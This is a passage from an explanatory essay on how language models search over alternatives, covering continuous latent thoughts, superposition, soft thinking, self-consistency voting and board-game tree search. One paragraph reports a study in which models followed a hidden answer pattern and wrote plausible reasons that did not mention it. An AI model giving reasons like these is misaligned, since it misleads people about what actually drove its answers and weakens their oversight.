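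### Feeding a thought back into the network

A model can carry more information from one pass to the next instead of repeating layers within a pass. Ordinarily, the bottom layer receives only the sampled token. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, that is at most 17 bits, although the network has just computed thousands of numbers.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. The model takes the list of numbers that would normally determine the next token, called a continuous thought, and uses it directly as the next input without producing a token. Each thought takes another pass through the whole network, so in a small GPT-2 model with 12 layers, six thoughts and a final pass add up to 84 layers in sequence.

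Hao and colleagues first trained the model to write out its reasoning, then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts, starting with the first step. They tested it on ProsQA, a set of puzzles made of statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus". The statements form a graph, and the model has to work out which of two categories someone called Alex belongs to.

The researchers investigated what the thoughts contained by making the model switch to writing after one or two of them and measuring the probability of each category it might name next. In one puzzle, four categories followed directly from Alex. After one thought, "lempus" was the most probable, at 33%. After two, "rorpus" had a probability of 87%, although it follows from "grimpus" and not from "lempus". Hao and colleagues interpret this as breadth-first search, which examines every option one step away, then every option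 two steps away, and so on.

Their own control experiment weakens this interpretation. They trained another model in the same way but replaced the continuous thoughts with filler tokens, which add no serial depth:

| Method | ProsQA | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answer only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut's training with filler tokens | 96.6% | 24.1% |

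On ProsQA, filler worked almost as well as thoughts, so nearly all of the improvement came from the training method. The model did not need to search through a sequence of thoughts to solve these puzzles. Feeding thoughts back helped with maths, though less than writing the steps down. But a maths problem with one solution path does not require comparing alternatives.

The switch from thoughts to writing is also hard to interpret. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) points out that Coconut was trained to produce this mixture of thoughts and writing, so its ability to do so is unsurprising. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that, with fewer thoughts than usual, the original Coconut tended to answer without writing the remaining steps. It wrote those steps correctly only after the researchers changed its training.

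### Can one thought hold many paths?

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that continuous thoughts can, in principle, support a parallel search through a graph. Suppose A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E. In their construction, each node has its own list of numbers, and the lists point in perpendicular directions, so the network can add several together and still tell which ones are in the sum. Starting from A, the first thought is (A + B + C)/√3 and the second is (A + B + C + D + E)/√5. In general, thought *c* is

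(1/√|*V*_*c*|) × the sum of the lists for all nodes in *V*_*c*

where *V*_*c* is the set of nodes within *c* steps of the start and |*V*_*c*| is the number of nodes in it. Dividing by the square root keeps every thought the same length.

The network needs only two layers to get from one thought to the next. The first layer stores both ends of each link together. In the second, attention finds every link that starts at a node in the current thought and adds the node at the link's other end to the sum. After enough thoughts, the network checks which of two possible goals is in the sum.

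If every reachable node is within ten steps of the start, ten thoughts are enough, even in a graph with 1,000 nodes. The best known method for written reasoning in a network with a fixed number of layers uses a number of tokens that grows with the square of the number of nodes, which could mean about a million here. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that written reasoning needs this many.

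The proof saves serial steps by using more width. Each node has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, so the lists have to be at least as long as the number of nodes. A real network could use shorter lists if the directions only had to be nearly perpendicular, but the nodes would then interfere with one another more.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them with continuous thoughts. With written reasoning, a two-layer network solved about 75% and a 12-layer network solved 83%. Guessing would solve 50%. When the network produced its first thought, links from reachable nodes received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other links. The thoughts were more similar to the lists for reachable nodes than to the lists for other nodes.

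The training examples contained only the correct path, so the network learned to represent the other nodes without being directly taught to. It still favoured the correct path, especially in the later thoughts. A version trained with randomly chosen nodes at the right distance was just as accurate.

These thoughts represent several alternatives, but the network evaluates them only in a limited sense. The sum contains every node the network can reach, but not the route to each one. If the goal is E, the second thought shows that A leads to E, but not whether to go through B or C. This is enough to answer ProsQA's question. To choose a first step, the network would have to keep a separate sum for each option or trace the route back through its earlier thoughts.

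### When one path takes over

Ordinary language models do not seem to follow several reasoning paths at once when they receive a mixture of tokens. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines "soft thinking", in which a model receives a weighted average of possible next tokens instead of a single token. If one word has a probability of 60% and another 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the list of numbers representing the first word plus 0.4 times the list representing the second.

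The researchers tested three models with 32 billion weights each on eight sets of maths, science and programming problems. Soft thinking scored two to six percentage points lower on average than ordinary sampling. They then compared one model's predictions after the mixture of words with its predictions after each word alone, over nearly a million reasoning steps. The predictions after the mixture were usually almost identical to those after the more probable word, and very different from those after the second word.

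A logit lens showed that words associated with both paths became more prominent in the first two or three layers, but the first path took over in later layers. This resembles the earlier experiment in which Claude received a mixture of two countries and its activity soon settled on one. Adding random noise to the weights improved soft thinking, because the model no longer followed the most probable word at every step.

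Wu and colleagues used models that had never trained on mixtures, while Zhu and colleagues trained theirs from scratch to use continuous thoughts. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) compared both approaches with a third, adapting an existing language model to continuous thoughts. Only the networks trained from scratch showed signs of holding several candidates at once. The other models either settled on one candidate or used a shortcut that did not need the remaining candidates.

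So a network can learn to represent many paths in one thought, but being able to feed a thought back in as input doesn't guarantee that it will. The evidence that networks can learn this comes from very small ones. According to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, it is unclear whether the result holds for networks with more than two layers.

### Keeping both the word and the thought

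Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine continuous thoughts with ordinary text. Their model samples a token as usual, but the next pass receives both the token and the last layer's numbers from the previous pass. It computes the input as

(*W*₁*h*) × σ(*W*₂*e*)

where *h* is the list from the last layer, *e* is the list for the token, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of learned weights, and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The token thus controls how much of each part of the thought gets through.

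Even the first layer can use what the last layer computed one token earlier, unlike in an ordinary transformer. If the network identified Ana's husband only in its last layers, as in the earlier example, it could retrieve his birthplace during the next pass.

Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. In the version with the most training compute, feeding the thoughts back raised the score on school maths from 68.1% to 70.7%, and an extra pass over the question raised it to 73.1%. A standard transformer trained on the same amount of text scored 68.4%, but training the new model took about 1.5 times as much compute. Before further training on instructions, the model also tended to write shorter reasoning when it could feed thoughts back. It may have stored intermediate results in its thoughts, but the researchers did not test whether it stored rival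 answers there.

Wang and colleagues write that their design does not add serial depth in the usual sense, while Sheffield and colleagues, who measure depth differently, count it as a large increase. An 80-layer model runs 80,000 layers in sequence over a thousand tokens, whether it passes a word or a thought from each step to the next. Sheffield and colleagues count only chains of layers that bypass readable words. In Wang and colleagues' design, such a chain can run through all 80,000 layers instead of just 80.

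Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the direction information can travel also matters. In an older type of recurrent network, each layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token, so information can move up through the layers or on to the next token but can't return to a lower layer. The longest path through 80 layers and 1,000 tokens is about 1,080 steps, compared with 80,000 when the last layer feeds into the first.

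### Deciding from a few samples

A standard model can commit too early when it samples a token. In the line of verse with three possible endings, drawing "a" after "His hunger was" rules out both endings that start with "like", even though together they were more probable than the one that starts with "a". Traces of "like" may remain in the network's stored activity, and the model can write a correction, but it can't delete the "a".

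Some psychologists think people also decide from very few samples. In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul and colleagues ask how many samples a person should draw from their own beliefs before acting. Suppose one of two options has a 70% chance of being right, and each sample favours that option 70% of the time. Someone who follows a single sample will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Following the majority of three samples raises this to 61%, and unlimited samples raise it to 70%.

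But samples take time. If acting takes ten seconds and each sample takes one second, a person makes about 5.0 correct choices per 100 seconds by guessing, 5.3 with one sample and 4.7 with three. One sample is the best policy here, although it involves no comparison. It would be a bad policy for rare dangers, because even five samples have only about a 5% chance of including an outcome that happens 1% of the time.

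This argument shows that a few samples can be enough, but it doesn't show that people use only a few. In 2008, Vul and Harold Pashler found some evidence that they do by asking people the same factual questions twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and waiting three weeks between guesses increased the benefit. We would expect this if each guess drew on only part of what the person knew.

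The earlier finding that generally good options tend to come to mind seems to extend to quantities. Adam Bear and colleagues found in 2020 that the first number people think of for a quantity, such as hours of television per day, tends to combine what they think is average with what they think is ideal. In 2025, Sarath Sivaprasad and colleagues reported a similar pattern in language models, whose samples shifted from the statistical average towards an ideal value.

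The similarity is in which options come up, and a model could learn it from human writing without sharing the process that produces it in people. A person can also imagine an option, reject it and imagine another before acting, whereas a model that has to answer immediately outputs the first option it samples.

### Many answers and a judge

A program can make up for this by running the model many times and choosing among its answers. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency, a method that samples many written solutions to a problem and chooses the most common final answer. With 40 solutions per problem, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school maths from 56.5% to 74.4%.

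Voting works if the right answer is the most common one. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

A scorer can do better by picking out a right answer even when it is rare. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 89% of the time, so a perfect scorer would reach 89%. Bradley Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems when it had one attempt at each. When it had 250 attempts, at least one succeeded on 56% of the problems. Programmers can often identify a working solution by running tests. On problems without an automatic check, votes and learned scorers stopped improving after several hundred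 samples, even though right answers kept appearing in further samples.

Sampling many answers from a model and scoring them passes all four tests for search, but the program around the model does the searching. If 40 runs produce 40 answers, no run has access to the others, and each might rely entirely on recognition. The program stores the answers and compares them after the runs finish.

With enough chips, all 40 runs can happen at the same time, and comparing their scores in pairs to find the best takes only six more rounds. The procedure can therefore try more alternatives with little extra serial time. Choosing by vote is weaker evidence of search than choosing by score, because voting counts how often each answer appears without evaluating its consequences.

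### Writing the alternatives down

A model can also collect alternatives within one text. Asked to choose a chess move, it might write that taking a pawn loses the queen, that moving the king is safe but passive, and that a rook move wins a piece. Each evaluation stays in the text, so the model can attend to all three when it writes its choice. Writing them out spreads the comparison over many passes, when it would otherwise have to fit into one.

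With chain of thought, a model can track five cups through a series of swaps by writing down their positions after each swap. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so the same layers can handle every step however long the series is. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve problems of this kind if it writes a number of tokens proportional to the input's length. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of that length, a suitable transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

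These include the planning problems with uncertain outcomes that fast parallel methods seem unable to solve. A model can write down the values for the last step of the plan, use them to write the values for the step before, and so on. This lets it do more steps in sequence, but it must write one token at a time. With 1,000 states, a five-step plan requires at least 5,000 written values, whereas a wide enough network could do the same calculation in five rounds of parallel computation.

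Most written reasoning follows a single path, as when a model solves an equation line by line, rather than searching through alternatives. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2024) taught a model to search in writing, using a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, a player might try 7 × 5 = 35, give up on it, and then find that 7 × 3 = 21 and 5 − 2 = 3 add up to 24. The researchers trained one model on complete searches, including the dead ends, and another only on the best solutions. The first was 25% more accurate, which suggests that practice at going back and trying something else helped.

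A model's written comparison of alternatives does not always determine its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models several solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. To test whether a model uses its written comparison, researchers could swap the evaluations of two alternatives, let the model continue from there and see whether its choice changes.

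### Language models that search board games

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared search by an outside program with search in the model's own text. They trained language models on Connect Four, Hex, chess and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Given a position, the models could write out the possible moves, an estimated value for each, and the position after a chosen move, so they could follow a game without a separate program to apply the rules.

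In external search, a program builds a tree of moves and calls the model to fill it in. The program repeatedly follows the most promising branch, asks the model to evaluate the new position, and updates the averages along the way. A common rule for choosing the branch is to pick the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the probability the model gave it before the search, *n* is the number of visits to that move, *N* is the number of visits to all moves, and *c* sets how much to explore. Suppose *c* is 1 and there have been nine visits. Move A has a value of 0.55, a probability of 0.6 and eight visits, so it scores 0.75. Move B has a value of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and one visit, so it scores 0.95. The program therefore examines B next, although A has the higher average value so far.

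In internal search, the model writes out the search tree as one long text, with moves, replies and evaluations, and then writes its choice. No outside program decides which branch comes next.

Both external and internal search made the models play substantially better. In chess, they reached grandmaster level while examining far fewer positions than ordinary chess programs do, closer to the number a person might consider. These systems pass the four tests more clearly than Leela does in a single pass, because the alternatives and their values can be read directly. In external search, the program is also guaranteed to use the values, but in internal search the model could fail to use what it has written, though the improvement in play suggests that it usually does use it.

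Internal search uses a lot of serial time. If a model took ten tokens to write and evaluate each of the 39 positions in the small game, it would need 390 forward passes, or 31,200 layers in sequence in an 80-layer network. The earlier estimate for a parallel search in one pass was 30 layers. Mistakes can also build up. If each evaluation were right 99% of the time, all 39 would be right only 68% of the time, although many errors would not change the final choice.

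| | Serial depth | Memory for alternatives | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | About 100 neural steps a second, growing with thinking time | Ongoing neural activity, which may represent options in turn | When the person acts; they can return to an option before then |
| Single forward pass | Fixed by the number of layers | Activity at different positions, limited by the network's width | To one token, at the end of the pass |
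| Looped network | Grows with the number of loops | The same width, updated in every loop | To one token, after the last loop |
| Written reasoning | Grows with the number of tokens | The text, which the model can reread | To each word as it is written, but to an answer only at the end |
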